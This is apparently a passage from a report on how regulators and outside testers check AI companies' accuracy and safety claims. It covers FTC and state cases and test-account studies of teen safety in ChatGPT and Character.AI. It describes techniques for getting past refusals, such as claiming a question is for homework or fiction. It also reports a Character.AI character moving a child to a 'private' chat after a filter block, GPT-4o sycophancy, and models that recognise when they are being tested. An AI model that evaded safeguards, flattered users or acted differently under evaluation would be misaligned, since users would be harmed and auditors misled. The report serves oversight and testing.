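They also have to choose a measure that fits the harm. The FTC's complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating, which happens when a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. The 53.2% figure is about the opposite mistake, when the detector takes AI writing for human writing. A student needs to know how often the tool flags honest work, which on the assumption above is about 4% of the time. A marketer checking whether others will recognise AI-written copy needs to know how often the tool misses AI text, and for that purpose it was, as the FTC put it, barely better than a coin toss.

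The final step is to compare the test results with the claim, and both 74.5% and 53.2% are far below 98.3%. The students had tested the model rather than Workado's product, which coloured a customer's text sentence by sentence, so their figures only estimate the accuracy customers got. This did not weaken the FTC's case much, because the agency charged that the claim was false or unsubstantiated, and Workado had no test of its own to support it.

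The FTC approved the final order against Workado 3–0 in August 2025. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of an AI detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the company must post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, and that the order generally lasts 20 years.

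The evidence also has to be recent enough. According to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*, this means Workado must keep repeating its tests as AI writing programs change. The order does not set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could lawfully sell a detector that is right 60% of the time if it advertised that figure and had tests to support it.

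### A precise figure without a definition: Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI system generates. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time when the state investigated.

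In a September 2024 press release, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton said that Pieces Technologies' metrics were "likely inaccurate". He gave no measured rate to compare with the advertised one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was wrong or by how much. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figure and said the press release misrepresented the settlement agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

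Nobody can test the claim without knowing what Pieces counted, although it looks as precise as Workado's. The company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by then. A rate per summary would allow fewer than 54 severe errors in all of them, while a rate per statement would allow almost 2,700 if each summary contained 50 statements.

Someone also has to decide which errors are severe. Leaving out a penicillin allergy surely counts, but giving the wrong date for a scan might not. An auditor would need clinicians to compare summaries with the full records, preferably without seeing one another's verdicts, and to report how often they disagreed. To test a rate this low, the clinicians would have to check hundreds of thousands of summaries. Pieces said it had been developing a risk classification for hallucinations because the industry lacked one.

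For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the result, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces can avoid this by hiring an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and about misuse that makes errors more likely. Pieces paid no penalty. Hospitals can better question future advertised figures, but the case did not give them an independent error rate for the software they already used.

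### A public test that already existed: IntelliVision

In December 2024 the FTC charged that IntelliVision, a Californian company, had made false or unsupported claims about the facial recognition software it sold, which its parent company built into home security products. The claims were that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on "millions of faces", had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and could not be fooled with a photo.

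The FTC could check the accuracy claim against published test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, which tests facial recognition algorithms that companies submit. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, they were not among the 100 best by false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to match two images of the same person. Their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth.

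NIST's results are about the best evidence an authority can get on a comparative claim, because a neutral laboratory gave competitors the same test and the company had chosen to take part. But NIST tested only the algorithm, which may perform differently in a panel beside a front door, with a cheap camera and poor light.

The FTC challenged IntelliVision's claim to have trained on "millions of faces", which had to be checked against records. IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. Elsewhere on its website, the company had written "millions of images", which may have been true if the variants are counted.

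IntelliVision's claim about photos had no exceptions, so one photo that fooled the software would refute it, while no number of failed attempts could prove it. The FTC alleged that the company's own tests were not good enough to support an unqualified promise, but did not report fooling the software itself.

Under the settlement, IntelliVision may not misrepresent the accuracy of its software, its performance across sexes, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fake faces. It needs competent and reliable testing before making claims about any of these. The order became final in January 2025 and runs for 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The FTC warned that each breach of a final order could cost up to $51,744.

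### A missing warning: DeepSeek in Italy

A company can also mislead people by leaving something out. Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, AGCM, opened a case against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek in April 2025. According to a document from AGCOM, the country's communications regulator, AGCM alleged that DeepSeek had not told users clearly, immediately and intelligibly enough that its models might hallucinate.

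AGCM's question was whether users learned in time that the chatbot could give false answers. Chatbots are known to do this, so AGCM did not need an error rate. Investigators can answer much of the question by checking what appears on the screen, in which language and when. According to the legal blog GALA, DeepSeek's terms, including the part on hallucinations, were available only in English.

DeepSeek offered commitments in September and revised them in November, according to AGCM's decision. It promised an Italian translation of its terms, clearer information about hallucinations and technical measures against them. AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case in December. In April 2026, it publicised the outcome in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, along with similar commitments from the French company Mistral and the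 operator of the NOVA AI service. AGCM found no infringement and imposed no fines, PPC Land (2026) reports. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes a 120-day period to comply before fines become possible.

Italian users got a remedy less than nine months after the case began, which is quick for consumer litigation. The authority can check a translation or a banner in minutes. To find out whether the technical measures and warnings worked, it would have to measure false answers before and after the measures were introduced and study whether people who saw the warnings became more careful.

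### "Safe", "unbiased" and "truthful"

Many companies advertise qualities that have no obvious unit of measurement. Auditors can still test narrower claims that consumers might reasonably think the advertised claim includes.

| Advertised claim | A statement auditors could test | How they could test it | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe for teenagers" | The chatbot never gives self-harm instructions to users with a stated age of 13 to 17 | Conversations from test accounts | Whether months of use leave teenagers better or worse off |
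| "Unbiased" | Facial recognition software wrongly matches women no more often than men | Images of people whose identity and sex are known | Whether equal error rates are the right idea of fairness |
| "Truthful" | The chatbot gives the correct maximum dose of common medicines | Questions with an agreed answer key | How it handles disputed subjects, and what it leaves out |

The claim "safe for teenagers", which is at issue in the state suits against OpenAI, is the hardest of these to test fully. Some parents may take it as a promise that nothing terrible will happen, and others that the product is suitable for daily use. A survey can show which meanings are common. The company then needs evidence for each reasonable meaning. A list of blocked words, for example, would not support the claim that daily use is suitable for a 14-year-old.

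"Unbiased" has several definitions that can conflict. ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a program used in US courts, wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Statisticians later showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both definitions.

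The FTC did not have to define "bias" in the IntelliVision case. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to define it and called the question "open to philosophical and political dispute". But he argued that because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One of these was equal error rates, which its software did not have.

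### The FTC's proposed policy on AI answers

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some chatbot answers as deceptive even if the company had never advertised an accuracy figure. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". A company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal would therefore be deceiving its users. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports one example, a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC would not accept compliance with a state anti-discrimination law, such as Colorado's, as an excuse.

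The law firm Steptoe says the proposal targets deliberate design choices and does not treat hallucinations alone as violations. Another firm, Reed Smith, says companies could protect themselves by telling users, clearly and repeatedly, which objectives their systems prioritize.

An auditor who tries to apply the method from the Workado case may have no claim to test. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, examined what the major AI providers tell customers and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the idea of an implied promise about all outputs departs from the FTC's own policy on deception.

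Choosing a measure is no easier. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their joint *Comments* (2026), accept that accuracy is easy to understand for a program that makes medical diagnoses, because testers can compare its output with cases whose answer they know. But they call the concept "incoherent" for a chatbot as a whole, and compare it to asking whether a search engine is accurate. They also argue that there is no unaltered version to use as a baseline, because a model is of little practical use after its first round of training and developers have to make choices about its behaviour to turn it into a product. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of OpenAI's decision to tone down an overly flattering model, which it regards as a subjective editorial choice.

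These objections are convincing against giving a whole chatbot an accuracy score, but weaker against cases about particular facts, where the three groups agree that an answer can be right or wrong. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to deny a medicine's known side effects, investigators could prove the case with the instruction and the false answers. But the subject of the FTC's example, historical injustices, is politically disputed, so the commissioners would first have to decide which answer was undistorted. The three groups argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids them from deciding this, and that a later Commission could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science.

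Part of the dispute is whether reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* attributes that idea to the FTC and rejects it. The Center is clearly right in some cases of facial recognition, because software that makes fewer false matches among women is both fairer and more accurate, but no similar test exists for an essay about colonial history.

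The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) points out that people rely on AI for financial, legal and medical help, which makes the integrity of its answers a consumer protection issue. This is a good reason to test for truthfulness, but investigators would still need to know how to score the test. Ferguson's reasoning about "bias" doesn't help much with that, because IntelliVision had chosen the word for its own advertising, whereas here the FTC would infer the promise and then decide what it means.

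### Whether this rewards vague advertising

Workado might have avoided trouble if it had advertised "advanced AI detection" instead of 98.3% accuracy. Critics can fairly object that authorities that focus on measurable claims punish companies for being specific, which encourages others to make vague claims.

The law partly prevents this. Under a 1984 FTC policy, which Ferguson quotes, companies need prior evidence for the reasonable interpretations of an advertisement, including implied claims they did not intend. If a company advertised a detector as a way for teachers to catch cheats, it would be implying that the detector works on student essays well enough to justify accusing someone. States also pursue companies that present AI products as substitutes for doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer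 Protection Laws* (2026). These companies imply professional competence without giving any figure. A company can also face an investigation over what it failed to mention, as DeepSeek did.

Sellers still benefit from vague claims. They can dispute any survey that investigators use to prove an implied claim, and the law allows general boasts, such as "the smartest assistant yet", that reasonable people do not take as fact. Likewise, the Pieces settlement requires the company to explain a metric only when it advertises one. If Pieces stopped publishing error rates, it would still have to warn hospitals about the risks it knows of, but the hospitals would no longer have a number to check.

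## Test accounts and standard question sets

An investigator can test whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers by opening an account with a stated age of 13 and talking to the chatbot. The investigator plays one kind of user over a whole conversation and sees everything that user would see, including warnings and suggested follow-up questions. A second method is to send the chatbot a fixed set of questions and score the answers. Every product then gets the same test, but single answers are poor evidence of how a chatbot behaves after a user has confided in it for an hour. Both methods need only black-box access, so campaign groups as well as governments can use them.

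### Designing the tests

Testers first write a persona, a short description of the user's age, home, interests and troubles. Basing it on complaints or known cases makes it harder for the company to argue that no such user exists. The account must match the persona. Testers record its stated birth date, country, subscription, settings and account age, and whether the chatbot can draw on earlier conversations, because any of these can change an answer.

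For a question set, the script is the list of questions. In a long conversation, testers can script only the opening messages, because they don't know how the chatbot will reply, but they can decide in advance what to do after each kind of reply. After a refusal, for example, the tester might claim once that the question is for a school project and then move on. Without such a rule, a determined tester can keep pushing until the chatbot responds badly, and two testers may get different results from the same product.

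A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so testers repeat each question in new conversations. The number of runs they need depends partly on how rare the failure is.

Auditors should also write the scoring rule before they see any answers. A scorer told only to flag "harmful" answers won't know what to do with one that warns against crash diets, gives a helpline number and then supplies a crash diet. Two people should score every answer without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third can settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the rule is unclear and the resulting percentage means little.

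Testers should keep every transcript, including those that show no problems, with dates, times and screen recordings. The company will compare the transcripts with its own logs, and a judge will want to know how many conversations went well.

### The 2025 test of ChatGPT

In July 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds in the US. One persona was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The group's report, *Fake Friend* (2025), prints the 20 questions written for each persona. The researchers allowed up to two hours per persona. They also accepted ChatGPT's suggestions for what to ask next if they thought these might lead to new harmful content. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they said the question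 was for a friend or a presentation.

The testers got a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 questions. Within two minutes, ChatGPT had advised one persona on how to cut herself "safely" and given another a plan for getting drunk. After 72 minutes, it had written suicide notes for the first persona.

The 53% figure that made the headlines comes from a different test. The researchers sent the same 60 questions, 20 times each, to the model behind ChatGPT through its API, an interface for programmers, and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful. The API has no registered age and lacks the app's instructions and settings, so these answers are weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats a user registered as 13. The group picked the model version closest to the app's, yet only 36 of the 60 questions produced at least one harmful answer through the API, compared with 45 in the app.

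All 638 harmful answers therefore came from those 36 questions, which the researchers asked 720 times in total. The model failed on them 89% of the time and never failed on the other 24, so the 53% largely reflects which questions the researchers chose. Some were about methods of suicide, while others were as mild as whether steroids make you taller. A different mix would have produced a different percentage. The 36 questions are better evidence than the percentage, because anyone could send them again and OpenAI could hardly dismiss such consistent failures as chance.

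The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the scores, and a third helped to resolve disagreements. This catches slips but is weaker than independent scoring, because a checker who can see the first verdict tends to agree with it. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed plans for it. Counting such answers as harmful seems right, since a teenager can ignore the warning and follow the plan.

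OpenAI said it was still refining how ChatGPT identifies and responds to sensitive situations, and that conversations can begin harmlessly and then shift. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that the company did not directly address the findings.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 let testers compare the product before and after a change. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran its full set of tests on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts once OpenAI had switched on the new protections. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

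Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But when the institute's clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of answers, down from 33%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Fowler works with the institute.

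The institute also reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals after the launch. That is a much better result than naming a hotline in 23% of answers, so the institute presumably counts other kinds of help as referrals. A chatbot that tells a suicidal 14-year-old to wake her mother, without mentioning a hotline, could then pass the referral measure while failing the hotline measure.

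The comparison doesn't prove that the teen protections caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. The institute could have checked this by sending the same prompts from adult accounts both times. The cause matters less in a deception case, because parents were relying on the product as it was after the launch.

The institute's testers also checked whether ChatGPT alerts parents when a child may be in danger. They received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, even after an hour's conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of earlier sensitive conversations. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*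 (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that the testers saw failures well after that period.

Teenagers who sign up as adults may never get these protections. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

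The institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control.

The group behind *Fake Friend*, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, ran a new test from 13 to 16 October. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the design. The researchers registered an account for a 13-year-old in each of four countries, linked each account to a parent's and waited at least a day, which should have avoided the delay OpenAI had disclosed. They asked 30 questions from each account, each in a new conversation. They then spent up to 20 more minutes following up on each answer they had judged safe, often saying the question was for homework, research or fiction.

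| Test by the Center | What the researchers tested | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, accounts | ChatGPT app, three accounts aged 13 | 20 per account, with follow-ups | 45 of 60 questions led to a harmful answer (75%) |
| 2025, API | The model, with no registered age | 60, each sent 20 times | 638 of 1,200 answers harmful (53%) |
| 2026, first answers | ChatGPT app, four accounts aged 13 | 30 per account | 49 of 120 answers harmful (41%) |
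| 2026, after follow-ups | The same accounts | Up to 20 more minutes on each safe answer | 98 of 120 tests led to a harmful answer (82%) |

The fall from 53% to 41% can't show whether ChatGPT improved, because the researchers changed the questions, the number of runs and how they accessed the model. Comparing answers within the 2026 test is more reliable. ChatGPT gave a safe first answer 71 times, and in 49 of those cases the researchers got a harmful answer by persisting.

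This test complicates the institute's inference that alerts depend on an account's history. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, even though the accounts had almost no history. The American and Canadian parents received none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days. OpenAI's software looks for signs of danger and a small team of reviewers then decides whether to contact the parent, so only the company's records can show at which step the process stopped when no alert arrived.

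OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that testers do not apply the method consistently across AI products. That criticism is fair for a test of one chatbot, but it doesn't address the concern of a parent who relied on OpenAI's promise.

### What the states found on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for safety and privacy protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several of the states had been investigating the company since a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy.

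Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states list several possible violations in the notice: characters that claimed to hold professional licences; sexual, violent and self-harm content that reached children; weak age checks; and misleading claims about safety. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that chatbots encouraged children to take illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. Part of the evidence comes from outside groups, including Common Sense Media, which rated the product an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers in an assessment.

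One test conversation that Brinsa quotes from the bankruptcy filings shows why whole conversations are worth testing. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old, and a character called Kai, who said he was 21, took part in a sexual exchange. After Character.AI's filter blocked a message, the character tried to move the conversation to a "private" chat and wrote that "no one can see us". A test that scored messages one at a time might have recorded the blocked message as a success for the filter.

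Kentucky was the only state whose attorney general had sued Character Technologies by then. The public version of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) blacks out the examples of individual chats, so much of that evidence is secret for now. Kentucky also cites a 60 Minutes programme from December 2025, in which researchers logged in with a false age, clicked past a suicide-help message and kept chatting. The company had announced new protections for children a few weeks earlier.

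Until late 2025, Character.AI relied on self-reported birth dates to determine users' ages. By March 2025 it had more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to its records. About 2.1 million of them had a stated age under 18, and the states think the company misclassified many other minors as adults. Investigators who open only accounts with a stated age of 13 would miss what happens to those children, so they also need accounts with a stated adult age from which they send messages that are clearly a child's.

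Pennsylvania's government, which sued Character.AI on 1 May 2026, used its own test account. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that an investigator from the state's licensing agency opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. One, called Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator wrote to Emilie about feeling sad and empty. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says the licence number was fake.

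This case suits a test account about as well as any could. The state wants to stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed doctors, so a single documented claim is useful evidence even if Emilie makes it to only one user in a hundred. The conversation doesn't show whether users believe the claim. The investigator knew that Emilie was a program, and Character.AI displays notices that its characters aren't real. Pennsylvania can argue that a character who insists she is licensed undermines those notices, but a survey or real users' complaints would be better evidence of that.

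### China's question banks

China tests chatbots with question sets before companies offer them to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess the safety of any public generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company does the assessment itself or hires another firm, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and terms of service. Officials there put their own questions to the product before passing the file to the national office, which publishes a list of accepted services. Companies that only build an app on an accepted model can usually follow a shorter local procedure.

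The national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge filings. It lists 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic discrimination to leaks of trade secrets and unreliable medical information. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31. It must also build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse to answer and one of questions it should not refuse.

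| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

The third test is sensible, and Western campaign groups could copy it. A chatbot can score perfectly on dangerous questions by refusing everything, but it would then fail the Chinese standard. The bank of questions a chatbot should answer covers Chinese history, politics, culture and health, so the company can't block those subjects.

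The pass mark for acceptable answers is a weaker test than it seems because it combines all the risks into one score. If one risk accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions, about 25 of them will appear in a sample of 1,000. The chatbot could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5%. A consumer authority that adopted the method would want a separate pass mark for each serious risk.

The company also writes its own questions, so it can train the chatbot on them until it passes. Officials limit this by asking questions the company hasn't seen, and the company has to keep its question bank up to date. Even if the company doesn't train on the questions, a pass is mainly evidence of how the chatbot answers single questions. The standard also gives heavy weight to political content, which has little to do with whether a product injures consumers.

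A standard question set can't test every rule proposed for companion chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules of December 2025 would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over when a user talks explicitly of suicide. To check the reminder, a tester would have to pose as a user for two hours. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would also need a safety assessment.

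### What each method can prove

If a test account gets self-harm advice from ChatGPT, the test shows that a user with the same settings who sent the same messages that day could have received it. Measuring how often real teenagers get such advice requires records of real conversations, because testers choose difficult subjects and press for answers, which most users don't. Companies are right to object when a campaign group presents the percentage of harmful responses in its tests as the risk to an average child.

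The objection is weaker for protections meant for exceptional users. OpenAI built its alerts for the unusual teenager who spends an hour asking about suicide, so a test of the alerts has to imitate one. A company can't reasonably reject that test on the grounds that most teenagers ask about homework.

Finding no failure proves less than finding one. If an investigator talks to a companion app for ten hours without trouble, they learn that the problem isn't constant, but they learn little about what happens to a lonely user in the third month of use.

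Fixed question sets are better for comparisons. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the Center sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, and found the newer model more likely to give harmful answers. That finding also depends on the choice of prompts, but both models received the same ones, so the choice alone can't explain the difference.

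Comparisons become less reliable as companies learn the questions. *Fake Friend* prints all 60, and OpenAI could train a model to refuse every one without making it safer for a teenager who words the request differently. Authorities can keep some questions secret and replace others regularly, but they need to repeat part of the set each time to tell whether a product has changed. They can practically do this by exploring with test accounts, turning the failures into questions, and testing competing products with them. They can then publish examples and withhold the rest for the next round.

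### Legal protection for outside testers

Much of this testing breaks the companies' terms of service, which usually require accurate registration details and forbid users from bypassing safeguards or collecting answers automatically. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old breaks the rule on accurate details, and one who gets around a refusal by inventing a school presentation arguably bypasses a safeguard. The company can close the account, possibly during a test, or sue.

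Researchers who open false accounts face less criminal risk in the US than they used to. In 2020 a federal court held that opening such accounts to study discrimination does not violate the federal computer crime law, even if it breaches a website's terms. The Supreme Court read the same law narrowly a year later. Lawsuits by companies remain a threat. X, the social media company, sued the Center in 2023 over research into hate speech on its platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but even a successful defence may cost more than a small organisation can afford.

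In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems in good faith, protect users' privacy and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these testers. They would also promise not to close the testers' accounts, with an independent body to vet researchers or hear appeals. Companies could adopt this without new legislation, and some already protect people who report security flaws. But a company that writes its own promise can leave out embarrassing subjects or withdraw the promise after a bad report, so a law would protect testers better.

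Terms of service pose less risk to an authority than to outsiders, because undercover purchases are an ordinary part of consumer enforcement. The authority still has an interest in protecting outsiders, whose work often reaches court first. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Center says that *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Oregon would be wise to have its own staff repeat the important conversations, because OpenAI can attack a campaign group's motives more easily than a state investigator's recordings.

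Some tests are illegal without an exemption from the legislature, whatever the company promises. In many countries, a tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children commits a crime, even if the purpose was to check whether it would refuse. The British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers in November 2025.

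## Measuring behaviour that changes from user to user

A chatbot's failure rate depends on who the users are, how they write and which version they get. Investigators have to know what makes the answers vary before they can decide how many conversations to run, and with whom.

### Why the same chatbot gives different answers

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports a test that sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures, and classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, it changed for about 5% to 12%. Results varied most for requests for copyrighted text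 and least for requests about self-harm, so the number of repeats a test needs depends on its subject. The main chatbots use much larger models, and their percentages may differ.

Rewording a question can also change the answer. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the question changed between 8% and 23% of answers but left average accuracy the same, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed the changes. General-purpose models may be steadier. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed the clinical decisions of three leading models in under 9% of trials. The researchers could not distinguish this statistically from the 3% that changed when they repeated the original wording. Auditors need a retest figure like that 3% to avoid mistaking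 ordinary randomness for an effect of the wording.

An AI system's response can depend heavily on how a conversation unfolds. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses a script, developed with three mental health support workers, in which a user sends 21 messages about everyday tasks and also drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version all five hints come in the last message, and in the other they come one at a time. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%. The support workers expected almost the same response either way.

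Chatbots also differ in what they do when a user turns down help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help, nearly always in their first reply. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Both research teams tested the models through APIs, not the apps.

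*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports on 810 simulated mental health conversations. Concerning behaviour rose on average as the conversations went on, but some chatbots recovered after a bad start. Behaviour also varied with the simulated user's profile. A test that scores only the last answer would miss a harmful one in the middle of the conversation.

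Many chatbots store information about their users. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages from invented users who wanted agreement with doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while adding somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase from the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

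Harmless memories can also weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares models' responses to harmful requests with and without stored notes about a user's ordinary life. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the self-harm requests without memory and 20% to 40% with it, depending on the memory software. A new test account has no such history, so it may make a product look safer than it is for someone who has used it for months.

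Safeguards may be weaker in some languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government institutes from several countries. The models' safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. The institutes ran the test once in each language, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A chatbot can also become too cautious in another language. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of models in South Asian languages, found that one small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

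Companies also replace their models, and newer ones aren't always safer. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer version was quicker to stop recommending help. On a related problem, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. It gives no starting rate, so the rise could be from 20% to 30%, for example, or from 60% to 90%.

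A model may recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. Their measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies scored higher than its predecessors.

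This does not show that models notice tests without being asked, or that they behave differently when they do. But evaluators already take the possibility seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Running more conversations would not solve this, since the same bias could affect all of them. More conversations also would not help if a company deliberately gave auditors' accounts safer answers.

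### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o with an obvious fault that its tests had missed. The new version flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's hidden instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

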